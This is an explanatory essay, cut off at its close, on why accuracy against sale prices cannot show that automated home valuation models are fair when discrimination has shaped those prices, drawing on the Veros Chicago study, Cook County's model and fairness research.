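# How to judge the fairness of home valuation models trained on prices shaped by discrimination

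## Sale prices, valuation models and two kinds of biased outcome

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a computer program that estimates what a property is worth, usually by learning from the sale prices of other properties. In the United States, mortgage lenders use AVMs to value homes as security for loans, and some local governments use them to set property taxes. An estimate that is too low can leave an owner unable to borrow against the home. Because American neighborhoods are still divided by race, regulators and researchers have asked whether AVMs treat Black and white neighborhoods alike. They usually check this by comparing a model's estimates with actual sale prices in each.

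Veros Real Estate Solutions, a California company that sells an AVM to lenders, ran a test of this kind in Chicago. Its chief executive, Bozorgi (2023), sent federal regulators the study, by Reena Agrawal and Eric Fox, with *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models 2023*. Agrawal and Fox compared the prices of homes sold in December 2021 with the model's estimates from immediately before each sale. The homes were in 50 ZIP codes, 15 with a Black majority and 18 with a white majority. In the typical ZIP code, half of the estimates fell within about 2.4 percent of the price. Agrawal and Fox found no evidence that this median error grew with the Black share of residents, holding constant the age and size of homes, vacancies and the volume of sales. The p-value was 0.91, so if the Black share had no relation to the error, chance alone would produce a coefficient at least this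 large about nine times in ten.

Estimates more than 15 percent below the sale price were no more common in Black ZIP codes than elsewhere. Estimates more than 15 percent above it were slightly more common there, at about 7.1 percent of sales where half of the residents were Black, compared with 5.7 percent where none were. Agrawal and Fox reported finding no evidence of racial bias. Another vendor, HouseCanary, reached the same conclusion about its own AVM, according to National Mortgage Professional's *HouseCanary*. But an Urban Institute study, which National Mortgage News compared with the Veros result in *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*, found larger percentage errors in mostly Black neighborhoods.

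Even if the Veros result held exactly in every city, the valuations could still be biased. Suppose a house in a Black neighborhood sells for $180,000 but would have sold for $200,000 without discrimination. A model that values it at $180,000 matches the sale price but is $20,000 below the fair-market price. The Chicago data can't reveal this gap because they only allow estimates to be compared with sale prices. Agrawal and Fox call it a "legitimate question" whether an AVM that relies on biased sale prices will give biased values, but their conclusion treats the Chicago comparison as an answer. The comparison can't answer the question if the estimate and the price carry the same discount.

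### How a valuation model works

Cook County, which includes Chicago, publishes the code of the AVM behind its property taxes, so outsiders can follow how it works, unlike Veros's. According to the Cook County Assessor's Office's *model-res-avm*, the model is meant to estimate what every home in the county would have sold for had it sold last year. The staff start with nine years of sales, roughly 400,000 records with about 100 features each. These features include the building's size and age, its school district, its distance from public transport, flood risk, airport noise and census data on the surrounding area.

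The program looks for patterns that connect these features with prices. In *How Residential Property Is Valued*, the Cook County Assessor's Office gives an invented example in which each extra square foot adds $50, each year of age subtracts $500 and a porch adds $5,000. A house that is 200 square feet larger and ten years older than its neighbor, and has a porch the neighbor lacks, would be valued $10,000 higher, because the space adds $10,000, the age subtracts $5,000 and the porch adds $5,000. A statistical model that explains a home's price by its features and location in this way is called a hedonic regression. For years, Cook County used a simple linear version for each township. Since 2021 it has used a single county-wide model made of many small decision trees, which can also capture patterns that don't follow a straight line, such as a porch adding more to the price of a large house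 than a small one.

The staff test the model by training it on the earliest 90 percent of sales and comparing its estimates with the prices of the most recent 10 percent. Once they are satisfied, they retrain it on all the sales and apply it to about 1.1 million properties, most of which have not sold recently. Analysts then review the results by neighborhood and correct individual values.

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. For an AVM, the label is usually the sale price, which is used both to train the model and to test it. The field's conventions encourage people to accept labels as accurate. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, follows the usual practice of calling the prediction target the "ground truth outcome", but also warns that past decisions may have encoded historical biases in the data.

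Assessors compare a home's estimated value with its sale price using the sales ratio, which is the estimate divided by the price. A home estimated at $190,000 that sells for $200,000 has a ratio of 0.95, and a ratio of 1.00 means that the two agree. The thresholds in the Veros study correspond to ratios below 0.85 and above 1.15. The imaginary $180,000 house has a ratio of 1.00. Its discrimination-free value, the price it would have sold for had discrimination not affected it, is $200,000. Dividing the estimate by that value would give 0.90, but nobody ever observes a home's discrimination-free value.

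A valuation model can reproduce a racial discount without any data on race. When homeowners ask whether its model accounts for a derelict building on their street, the Cook County Assessor's Office answers that the model already reflects anything that affects sale prices in a neighborhood. It does so through a neighborhood effect, essentially an adjustment for location estimated from local sales. This is a sensible way to account for a derelict building, but if buyers avoid a neighborhood because of its residents' race and prices are lower as a result, the same adjustment includes that discount in the valuations.

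Veros's AVM combines models that compare a home with recent nearby sales, hedonic models that estimate its price from its characteristics, and index models that scale its previous sale price by the change in local prices since then. When their estimates differ widely, the AVM returns either no value or one with a low confidence score. All of these methods start from past prices. Index models depend on them most directly, because an old discount on the house itself carries into today's estimate unless local prices have since caught up.

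### Appraisals, and who uses which

The traditional alternative is an appraisal, a licensed professional's written opinion of a property's market value. The appraiser inspects the home, picks a few comparable sales (recent sales of similar homes nearby), and adjusts their prices for differences from the home. If a comparable home sold for $210,000 and has an extra bathroom that the appraiser values at $10,000, its adjusted price is $200,000. The appraiser weighs the adjusted prices and settles on one value.

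Appraisers use judgment at each step and can reasonably justify a range of values, as the PAVE Task Force acknowledged in *Action Plan to Advance Property Appraisal and Valuation Equity* (2022). The task force brought together 13 federal agencies and offices to study racial bias in home valuation. In a sale, the contract price also pulls the appraiser's figure toward it. A refinancing has no contract price to anchor the appraisal.

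An AVM is cheaper and faster than an appraisal, but nobody visits the home. Cook County's records list over 98 percent of homes as being in the same condition, so its model leaves condition out. An appraiser would notice a new kitchen or a leaking roof, but may also notice who lives there. Vendors emphasize this difference, and Bozorgi calls AVMs "completely blind" to the people in a transaction. An AVM does avoid bias from an appraiser's reaction to the owner, but bias can still enter through comparable sales, which both AVMs and appraisers use. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, made the same point about data more generally in *Algorithms, artificial intelligence, and fairness in home appraisals*, warning that automated models can embed the human bias they are supposed to correct.

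The two methods also affect each other's results. The PAVE Task Force describes how a low appraisal can lead a buyer and seller to renegotiate a lower price. That price then goes on the public record, where the next appraiser may pick it as a comparable sale and an AVM can train on it. A low appraisal in a refinancing does not generally spread this way, because no sale follows.

Appraisals are still the most common type of valuation when people buy or refinance a home, according to the CFPB. But six federal agencies noted in *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024) that lenders were increasingly using AVMs, both to decide on new loans and to monitor existing ones. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, run their own AVMs. The agencies' rule, in force since October 1, 2025, requires quality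 controls for AVMs used in many mortgage decisions.

AVMs also help the companies that buy mortgages decide on appraisal waivers, which let a loan go ahead without an appraisal. Waivers become more attractive when appraisers are scarce. McNamara (2026), in *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch*, reported that the lenders AnnieMac and Lower were relying on waivers as a new reporting standard threatened to shrink the aging appraisal profession.

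### Measurement bias and historical bias

Here, a label is biased when it differs systematically from the quantity the model is supposed to estimate, and the gap differs by group. This bias can arise in two different ways. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gave them the names that much of the field now uses.

Measurement bias arises when the record of what happened is wrong. In the standard example, developers train crime models on arrests because nobody has a full record of who committed offenses. If the police patrol one neighborhood more heavily than another, the same offense is more likely to lead to an arrest there, and the data exaggerate the difference between the two places. The same kind of bias would arise in housing if a developer trained a model on appraised values and appraisers had marked down Black-owned homes,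 because the appraisals would be lower than the prices those homes could sell for.

Historical bias arises when a record is accurate but discrimination shaped the outcome it records. The deed for the $180,000 house, for example, correctly states what the buyer paid, but discrimination shaped that price. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors in data collection from data that reflect structural discrimination.

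Sources define measurement bias somewhat differently. Suresh and Guttag count a label as a biased measurement whenever it is a poor stand-in for the intended quantity, and *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023) does the same. Under this broad definition, a sale price shaped by discrimination is a biased measurement if the model is meant to estimate the home's discrimination-free value, but not if it is meant to estimate the market price. The narrow definition, which limits measurement bias to records that are wrong about what happened, suits housing better because it distinguishes a price that was recorded incorrectly from one that a buyer actually paid.

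The distinction matters because engineers often call bad labels "noisy", which suggests random errors around a true value, such as an annotator labeling a photo of a dog as a cat. Random errors tend to average out as the data grow, and rechecking the records can catch them. Sale prices contain some of these errors, and some sales are poor evidence of market value, such as a transfer between relatives. The Cook County Assessor's Office screens for both problems. Its software flags prices unusually far from the average for their area and property type, checks for matching last names and foreclosures, and excludes flagged sales from both the training data and the sales ratio statistics.

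Most of the remaining sale records accurately show what people agreed to pay, but the screening does not detect a racial discount in those prices. The software compares each price with others in the same area, so a discount on every home in a neighborhood also lowers the average, and no single sale stands out.

More data doesn't help either. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One has a smile detector that often misses women's smiles, and she fixes it by collecting more photographs of women. The other has a model that learned from human ratings of job candidates and scores women low. He collects more ratings of women, but the model doesn't improve because the new ratings come from the same kind of raters. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) states that more data can compensate for a skewed sample but not for measurement bias or historical bias. Ten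 times as many sales would only give Cook County a more precise estimate of the discounted price.

### How discrimination could enter prices

All of this matters only if discrimination has affected sale prices. History gives good reason to suspect that it has, though only price data can show how large any discount is today. When appraisal became a profession in the 1930s, appraisers openly treated race as a factor in value. Frederick Babcock wrote in his influential 1931 manual, quoted by the PAVE Task Force, that "racial heritage and tendencies seem to be of paramount importance".

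Federal mortgage programs took up the idea. Congress created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation in 1933 to refinance troubled mortgages, and its staff mapped cities by lending risk, from A (green) to D (red). Black neighborhoods invariably got a D, according to the historian Kenneth Jackson. The maps gave their name to redlining, the practice of refusing credit, or offering it on worse terms, because of who lives in an area. Researchers still dispute whether the maps changed lending or only recorded what lenders already did. The Federal Housing Administration's 1936 underwriting manual listed "inharmonious racial groups" among the influences from which a neighborhood needed protection. The agency also encouraged lenders to count in a property's favor restrictive covenants, which were deed clauses that could bar sales to Black buyers.

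Discrimination could push sale prices down or up, so the direction of the bias in an old sale price is not certain in advance. Where lenders refuse mortgages, fewer people can bid for a home, which could lower its price. Owners who cannot borrow also put off repairs. Part of the low price then reflects real defects, such as a leaking roof, and it is hard to say how much of the gap to call a discount. Discrimination could also raise prices. The task force notes that predatory agents sold dilapidated homes to Black families at inflated prices, since those families had few other places to buy.

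The Fair Housing Act of 1968 banned racial discrimination in housing, but appraisers kept using neighborhood demographics. In 1976 the Justice Department sued four appraisal organizations for promoting standards that treated race as a negative factor in value. The settlement required them to declare the practice unlawful, and in 1988 Congress amended the Act to cover appraisals explicitly. American law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means unjustified, disproportionate harm to a protected group from a policy that is neutral on its face. An AVM that doesn't use racial data as an input rarely raises a question of disparate treatment, so a complaint that it passes on an old discount is usually about disparate impact.

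## Why accuracy against biased prices cannot establish fairness

Agrawal and Fox's comparison can't reveal a racial discount, and the same comparison couldn't reveal one in a city other than Chicago or with software other than Veros's. Call a home's discrimination-free value *V*, and let *d* be the share of that value lost to discrimination. A home in an affected neighborhood sells for about *V* × (1 − *d*). Elsewhere *d* is zero, so a home sells for about *V*.

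A model that learns well from these sales will estimate the average price of homes with the same recorded features in the same area. In an affected neighborhood, that average is *V* × (1 − *d*). An auditor calculates the group's sales ratio by dividing the average estimate by the average price, which is also *V* × (1 − *d*), so the ratio is 1.00 whether *d* is 1 percent or 40 percent. Other accuracy statistics, such as the median percentage error, also use only estimates and prices, so they can't reveal *d* either.

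Suppose two similar houses each have a discrimination-free value of $300,000. The one on Ash Street, in a white neighborhood, sells for $300,000. The one on Birch Street, in a Black neighborhood, sells for $255,000 because *d* is 15 percent there. A model that has learned local prices predicts both sale prices exactly, so it gets a perfect accuracy score. But its estimate for the Birch Street house is only 0.85 times the discrimination-free value.

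A model that correctly estimated the discrimination-free value would do worse on the test. It would value the Birch Street house at $300,000, or 1.18 times the sale price, and an auditor would conclude that it overvalues homes in Black neighborhoods by 18 percent. Veros found that estimates far above the sale price were slightly more common in Black ZIP codes, which could mean that the model made more mistakes there or that it reproduced only part of a discount.

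The discount cancels only if it is the same in the training sales and the test sales. If *d* fell from 15 to 10 percent between the two, the model would still estimate $255,000 for a house that now sells for $270,000, and the ratio would drop to 0.94. An accuracy test can therefore detect a change in the discount, but not its level. For the discount to cancel, it must also depend on the neighborhood rather than the seller. If buyers paid less to Black sellers wherever they lived, a model with no data on sellers would value their homes at the ordinary local price, and an auditor who knew the sellers' race would find ratios above 1.00.

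Researchers can see accuracy tests miss label bias when they introduce the bias themselves, because they still have the correct labels. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline parts of images, such as faces and skin lesions, using less accurate training outlines for one group. They report that standard scores, which measure how much two outlines overlap, do not reveal how common the labeling errors are or their direction. Such scores reduce complex errors to a single number, and the bias is even harder to detect when no correct outlines exist.

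Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, changed favorable labels to unfavorable ones for a disadvantaged group in seven datasets. They found that this label bias mattered more for fairness than removing members of the group from the training data. They could measure the harm because they changed only the training and validation labels, not the test labels. The developer of an automated valuation model has no set of sale prices unaffected by discrimination to test on.

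### The same prices without discrimination

Now suppose that buyers in this city don't discriminate at all. Birch Street lies on lower ground than Ash Street and farther from downtown. Buyers pay $30,000 less because of the flood risk and $15,000 less because of the commute, so the house there sells for $255,000. Every record could be the same as before, including the flood map and the distance to downtown. Only the buyers' reasons are different, and sale records don't include those.

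| | Ash Street | Birch Street, if buyers discriminate | Birch Street, if buyers mind floods and commuting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $300,000 | $255,000 | $255,000 |
| Model's estimate | $300,000 | $255,000 | $255,000 |
| Sales ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Discrimination-free value (unobserved) | $300,000 | $300,000 | $255,000 |
| Estimate divided by discrimination-free value | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

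The model undervalues the Birch Street house by $45,000 in one world and values it correctly in the other. Since the data, the estimates and the scores are identical in both, an auditor cannot use them to determine which world is the real one. Discrimination could also account for only part of the $45,000. If it accounts for $20,000, and flooding and commuting for the other $25,000, the discrimination-free value is $275,000 and *d* is about 7 percent. Any value of *d* fits a price of $255,000, provided that *V* is $255,000 divided by (1 − *d*).

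Statisticians say that a quantity like *d* is not identified, meaning that more than one value fits the data no matter how many records there are. Rho (2025) notes in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* that this problem is common when researchers try to estimate how a decision would have changed had the person's race been different. Rho therefore computes a range of possible values instead of a single one.

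An analyst has to add an assumption to estimate *d* from prices. Suppose that some white neighborhoods also flood and have long commutes. The analyst can estimate how much those drawbacks lower prices there, subtract that amount from the price gap on Birch Street, and attribute the rest to discrimination. This works only if buyers mind flooding equally in both places and the neighborhoods don't differ in some other way that buyers notice but the data omit, such as street noise. The analyst could instead look for a time when discrimination changed but flooding and commutes didn't, and assume that nothing else moved prices then. A second measure of value would also help, but the analyst would have to assume that it doesn't share the suspected bias.

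The claim that an accurate model is a fair one needs an assumption too, namely that *d* is zero.

### Measuring something that nobody observes

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) worked out a general version of this problem in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They distinguish the qualities that a decision-maker cares about, which they call constructs, from the measurements that stand in for them. A college might care about an applicant's potential but observe only test scores and grades. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies the same distinction to outcomes, with creditworthiness as the construct and loan default as its observable proxy. For a model meant to estimate discrimination-free value, that value is the construct and the sale price is the proxy.

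Friedler and colleagues define a decision process as fair if it gives similar results to people who are similar in the constructs. Nobody can check this directly, so any guarantee of fairness depends on an assumption about the constructs. They discuss two such assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that the measurements reflect the constructs with little distortion. "We're all equal" means that the groups don't really differ in the constructs, or that decision-makers should treat them as if they didn't.

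Each assumption supports a different method. If the measurements are faithful, a process that treats people with similar measurements similarly is fair. If the groups are equal, a process that gives them similar results doesn't discriminate. Friedler and colleagues show that each method's guarantee fails under the other assumption. Treating equal scores equally preserves the distortion when measurements understate one group's abilities, and equalizing results disadvantages the better-performing group when the groups really do differ.

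If we assume the Birch Street price is the house's true value, the house is worth $255,000 and the model is right. If we assume instead that similar houses are worth the same everywhere, it is worth $300,000 and the model's estimate is $45,000 too low. But if the price is lower because buyers worry about floods, a lender who made the second assumption would value a $255,000 house at $300,000. It would be a mistake to apply either assumption to a whole housing market.

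Neighborhoods differ in flood risk and commuting time, but the history of lending and appraisal gives good reason to doubt that prices reflect only such differences.

*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) presents a method for trading off competing fairness criteria, but acknowledges that the method can correct biased measurements only if the recorded outcomes are close to what they are meant to measure.

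Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain why developers so easily miss the problem. Computer scientists mostly judge a model by how well it predicts records held back from training. Social scientists also ask about construct validity, the evidence that a number measures what its users take it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree and describe seven aspects of it.

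An automated valuation model (AVM) does well on some kinds of validity. It has face validity because its values look plausible. It probably has predictive validity, meaning that its values help to predict related outcomes such as a neighborhood's rents. It may also have hypothesis validity, meaning that its values support accepted hypotheses about home values. Content validity is harder to establish because the sale price must capture all of the intended quantity and nothing else. Discriminant validity is also harder to establish because the values must not reflect things they shouldn't, such as buyers' attitudes to race. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the values, for example whether owners in some neighborhoods can borrow less.

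The remaining aspect, convergent validity, is agreement with other measures of the same thing, which is valuable only if those measures are sound. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer counts a new arrest as reoffending, so its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives "a false sense of security". So does agreement between two AVMs trained on the same sales, or between an AVM and an appraiser who uses the same comparable sales. HouseCanary's clean result therefore adds little to Veros's on this point.

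### Metrics that preserve existing bias

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, offer a quick way to tell whether a different fairness metric could help. They ask whether a perfect model, one that reproduces every label without error, is guaranteed to satisfy the metric. If so, they call the metric bias preserving, because a model can satisfy it while reproducing whatever bias the labels contain. Otherwise, they call it bias transforming.

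Equal sales ratios are a bias-preserving standard of fairness. A model that reproduced every sale price would have a ratio of 1.00 for every home, so it would meet the standard however much discrimination had distorted the prices. Comparisons of median error, or of the share of estimates more than 15 percent too low, are bias preserving for the same reason. In the wider field, Wachter and colleagues classify 13 of the 20 fairness metrics in a 2018 review as bias preserving, though the classification of two of them depends on whether a model can predict perfectly without using the protected characteristic.

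Their main example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020, when the pandemic prevented final exams. The algorithm adjusted students' predicted grades to match their school's past results. A strong student at a school with weak past results could receive a lower grade than she deserved, and this disproportionately affected poorer and ethnic minority students. Wachter and colleagues argue that the algorithm worked as designed, since it reproduced the historical pattern. The neighborhood effect in an AVM can similarly lower the estimated value of a good house.

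The best-known bias-transforming metric is demographic parity, which requires a model to give favorable decisions to the same share of each group. The simplest equivalent for valuations would be equal average estimates in Black and white neighborhoods. That makes little sense if the homes differ in size, so an auditor would use a conditional version that compares only homes that are alike in features the auditor has to choose.

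If the auditor compares houses of the same size and age, the model fails in both worlds, including the one where its estimate is right, because it values Birch Street $45,000 below Ash Street. If the auditor also requires the same flood risk and commute, Ash Street is no longer comparable. If every low-lying, distant neighborhood were Black and every other one white, the auditor would have no comparable houses across racial lines. A bias-transforming metric can flag a discount that equal sales ratios hide, but the auditor still has to decide which price differences are legitimate.

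Wachter and colleagues accept that this choice is open to dispute and that developers could pick features that suit them. They also warn that equalizing loan approvals blindly could leave people with debts they can't repay. They favor bias-transforming metrics because these require people to make the choice openly, where others can challenge it. Their argument draws on European Union law, which they read as aiming both to reduce existing inequality and to prevent new discrimination, so it doesn't carry over directly to the United States.

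Forcing a model to satisfy a different metric does not necessarily fix it either. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) cites work by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl in which enforcing common fairness criteria, including demographic parity, failed to correct biased labels and could make performance worse for most groups.

### How much bias would overturn a finding

Even if nobody can measure the bias in a label, an auditor can work out how much bias would change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) develops this kind of sensitivity analysis for criminal risk scores. The label is rearrest, but the quantity of interest is reoffending, and some people reoffend without being rearrested. Fogliato and colleagues call these people hidden recidivists and use α for their share of a group.

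To keep the main analysis simple, they assume that police never arrest an innocent person and that the records for Black defendants are complete. In effect, α then measures how much more often white offenders escape arrest, as a share of all white defendants. An appendix drops the assumption about Black defendants' records.

This example illustrates the method with round numbers close to COMPAS's recorded error rates for white defendants. Suppose the police rearrest 40 of 100 white defendants, and COMPAS had rated 19 of those 40 as low risk. Its false negative rate, the share of reoffenders it missed, then appears to be 48 percent.

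The analyst picks a value for α, say 0.12. This means that 12 of the 60 people with no new arrest did reoffend, which makes 52 reoffenders in all. Nobody knows which 12 they are, so the analyst works out the extremes. If COMPAS rated all 12 as low risk, it missed 31 of the 52 reoffenders, or 60 percent. If it rated all 12 as high risk, it missed 19, or 37 percent. The true rate lies between the two. The analyst repeats the calculation for larger and larger values of α, noting at which values the original conclusion could be false and at which it must be false.

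Fogliato and colleagues applied this to the dispute over COMPAS risk scores. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Defenders replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate. Some also attributed the unequal error rates to unequal rearrest rates. At an α of 0.12, the two groups reoffend equally often, but the gaps in error rates are larger than the recorded gaps for most ways of distributing the hidden recidivists.

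The finding that COMPAS was calibrated was fragile. With an α of 0.04, it could fail if the hidden recidivists had certain scores. With an α of 0.07, it failed whatever their scores were. In another version of the test, 20 hidden recidivists were enough to make it fail if they all scored 8 out of 10.

A small bias could also overturn the opposite finding. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The score would have been calibrated if 1,001 white reoffenders had escaped arrest, about 6.9 percent of all white reoffenders in the data. In these cases, the analyst places the hidden reoffenders where they most easily overturn the result. Stronger assumptions would narrow the bounds, but *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which reproduced them by computer, warns that unrealistic assumptions can make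 a sensitivity analysis dangerously misleading.

For home values, let *d* be the fraction by which discrimination lowers prices in a neighborhood. Multiplying the neighborhood's sales ratio by (1 − *d*) gives the ratio of its estimates to discrimination-free value. Suppose the sales ratio is 1.03 in Black neighborhoods and 1.00 in white ones, and *d* is zero in the white neighborhoods. The model seems to favor Black neighborhoods slightly. A discount of 2.9 percent in Black neighborhoods would erase this advantage, because 1.03 × 0.971 is 1.00, and a larger discount would mean that the model undervalues homes there. In general, the break-even discount is 1 − 1/*r*, where *r* is the sales ratio in Black neighborhoods divided by the ratio in white ones.

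If the two ratios are equal, the break-even discount is zero, so any discount means that the model undervalues homes in Black neighborhoods. If an auditor tolerates a shortfall of up to 5 percent, the finding of fairness holds only if *d* is no more than 5 percent. Five percent is about twice the median error that Veros reported for a typical ZIP code, so a discount could be much larger than a model's usual errors without affecting those errors. Determining whether real discounts are that large requires evidence from outside the accuracy test.

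### When biased selection reverses the bias

So far the argument has assumed that the homes that sell are typical of all homes. If discrimination also affects which homes sell, the model can be biased in an unexpected direction. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved that a model trained on the records of prejudiced decision-makers can favor the group they were prejudiced against, which they call bias reversal.

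The paper's main example is police searches. Officers search pedestrians who seem likely to be carrying something illegal, judging partly by behavior they don't record. A model trained on the results of those searches learns from unusually suspicious people, so it overestimates the risk of everyone else. If officers are prejudiced against Black pedestrians, they search them on weaker grounds. They then search more Black pedestrians who did nothing suspicious, so a smaller share of those searches find anything, and the model gives Black pedestrians lower risk scores. Greater prejudice among officers lowers those scores further.

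Rambachan and Roth illustrated the result with New York City's records of street stops from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They simulated different degrees of prejudice by deleting some of the searches. As the simulated prejudice grew, a model trained to predict whether a search would find contraband placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. A model trained to predict whether officers would search someone placed more Black pedestrians there, reproducing the prejudice.

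Housing is closer to another of their examples, in which prejudice leads to fewer records. A prejudiced manager hires Black applicants only if they are exceptionally good, partly in ways that the data don't capture. A model trained on the performance of those hired then overestimates how well Black applicants in general would perform, and favors them.

Something similar could happen with homes, because an unsold home has no price. Imagine that half the houses around Birch Street have been renovated, but the model has no data on renovation. Without discrimination, the renovated houses would sell for $320,000 and the others for $280,000, an average of $300,000. If lenders refuse to finance the unrenovated houses in this neighborhood, only the renovated ones sell. A model trained on those sales would value every house at $320,000, $20,000 above the average.

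Some of the conditions for bias reversal hold for home sales. Only homes that sell have a recent price, and buyers and lenders know things that the model doesn't. Cook County's model, for instance, leaves out a home's condition. Rambachan and Roth show that reversal can occur even when a model leaves out race, if the other features reveal a person's group, as location often does in a segregated city.

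But their proof also requires an unbiased label. A search either finds contraband or doesn't, and they assume that the police record the result honestly. A sale price shaped by discrimination is a biased label. If buyers also take 15 percent off every price around Birch Street, the renovated houses sell for $272,000, and the model values every house at that amount. This is still $28,000 below the average discrimination-free value. The gap would have been $45,000 if all the houses had sold, but it is smaller because only the better ones did.

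Selection could also increase the discount in recorded prices. A home sale has no single decision-maker like the police officer or the hiring manager, because the owner must also agree. If owners of renovated houses refuse the low offers and only unrenovated houses sell, the average recorded price falls to $238,000. A single low appraisal can lower the recorded price or end the sale, leaving no price on record.

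Bias reversal is therefore possible in housing, but Rambachan and Roth's theorem doesn't predict it where discrimination has lowered the prices themselves. Auditors could not tell from an accuracy test which effect is stronger, because they can score a model only on homes that sold. In each of these examples, the model's sales ratio is 1.00.

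## Whether a model should predict the market price or a price without discrimination

If buyers discriminate, $255,000 is the correct market price for the Birch Street house, but too low as an estimate of its price without discrimination. Sales data cannot settle which price the model should estimate. That depends on what people use the valuation for, and on whether they have any duty toward owners harmed by discrimination.

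### The professional definition of market value

Federal regulators have already chosen market value as the target for appraisers. *Appraisals*, a section of the online federal regulations (eCFR) that covers banks under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, defines it as the "most probable price which a property should bring in a competitive and open market". The definition assumes that the buyer and seller are typically motivated, well informed and acting in their own interests, that the home has had a reasonable time on the market, and that the price does not reflect special financing or concessions by the seller. Any appraisal that the rule requires must use this definition, and Fannie Mae's *Definition of Market Value* (2014) is almost identical.

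Market value in this sense can differ from the price on the deed. Suppose a seller pays $10,000 of the buyer's costs in return for a contract price of $265,000. An appraiser who uses that sale as a comparable must adjust for the concession, because it may have raised the price. So appraisers already adjust recorded prices for some influences, and a critic could argue that they should adjust for discrimination too. The definition requires an open market and a "fair sale", and a market is not fully open if race limits who can bid.

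The rest of the wording gives this argument little support. The definition does not mention discrimination, and a "typically motivated" buyer is presumably one who behaves as buyers usually do. If most buyers pay less in Black neighborhoods, a typical buyer does too. The exclusions also have a practical purpose. A concession affects one sale and is a poor guide to the next, but a discount that most buyers apply will probably recur. Read plainly, market value includes any racial discount, so a model that estimates a price without discrimination does not estimate market value.

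The appraisal profession defends predicting the market price. In early 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed removing its regulations on disparate impact, and the Appraisal Institute (2026), an association of more than 16,000 appraisers, endorsed the proposal in a letter. It argued that appraisals are "not policy choices" but professional judgments based on market data, that appraisers faced possible enforcement because values differ between communities, and that unequal outcomes alone do not prove discrimination. It still supported action against intentional discrimination and biased methods. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), a filing from civil rights groups, urged HUD to keep the regulations.

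The Appraisal Institute is right that a gap in values doesn't prove that an appraiser discriminated, since floods and long commutes could produce the same gap. But the market conditions that appraisers report can include discrimination by buyers and lenders, so an appraiser can follow every professional standard and still pass on the resulting discount. Regulators made a policy choice when they decided which influences on a price to exclude from the definition of market value, even though an appraiser makes none when she applies it.

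### What a lender can recover

If a borrower stops paying, the lender can take the home and sell it to recover the loan. The lender will get only what buyers will pay, even if discrimination has lowered that price. Howell (2023) argued in *Color Coded*, written testimony to a federal panel, that regulators should replace the comparable-sales method. But she also explained that the government first required appraisals for federally insured mortgages so that lenders wouldn't lend more than a home could be resold for after a default.

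Suppose a lender limits its loans to 80 percent of a home's value. It could lend up to $240,000 on a valuation of $300,000, or $204,000 on a valuation of $255,000. If the borrower on Birch Street soon defaults, the house sells for $255,000, and legal and selling costs take 10 percent, the lender keeps $229,500. It loses $10,500 if it made the larger loan, but recovers all of the smaller one, with $25,500 left over for the owner. If local prices had also fallen by 10 percent, the lender would keep $206,550, losing $33,450 on the larger loan and still nothing on the smaller one.

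The collateral argument is partly about protecting borrowers, because the larger loan is risky for the borrower too. If she has to move for work and pays 6 percent to sell the house, she keeps $239,700, which is $300 less than she owes. She would have to cover the difference from her savings, and any fall in prices would increase it.

Howell objects that appraisers rely on recent sales, even though a lender needs to know what a home would fetch at any time during a loan that may last decades. This is a fair criticism of using today's market price to value collateral, but it doesn't make discrimination-free value a better guide. Howell also reports that the gap in home values between white neighborhoods and comparable Black and Latino ones widened from 1980 to 2015. A lender who expected the gap to keep widening would have reason to lend less on Birch Street.

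A better objection is that resale prices partly depend on what lenders do. Howell and Korver-Glenn, in *Reassessing Value*, point out that most Americans buy homes with credit, so the demand that appraisers measure depends on how much people can borrow. If every lender accepted a value of $300,000 for the Birch Street house, buyers could bid more for it, and its price might rise toward that figure. One lender acting alone would probably take losses. Even lenders acting together would remove only the part of the discount that comes from scarce credit. If buyers who can easily borrow still avoid the street, the house will keep selling for about $255,000, and the larger loan will stay risky.

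### Carrying an old wrong into a new decision

Critics argue that a lender who relies on the market price gives the discount caused by discrimination new effects, even though the lender didn't create it. National Mortgage Professional's *Automating Appraisals No Panacea For Removing Bias* (2021) described racist pricing as "grandfathered in" to the comparable-sales method. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman has developed the most detailed account of why relying on facts produced by discrimination could be wrong.

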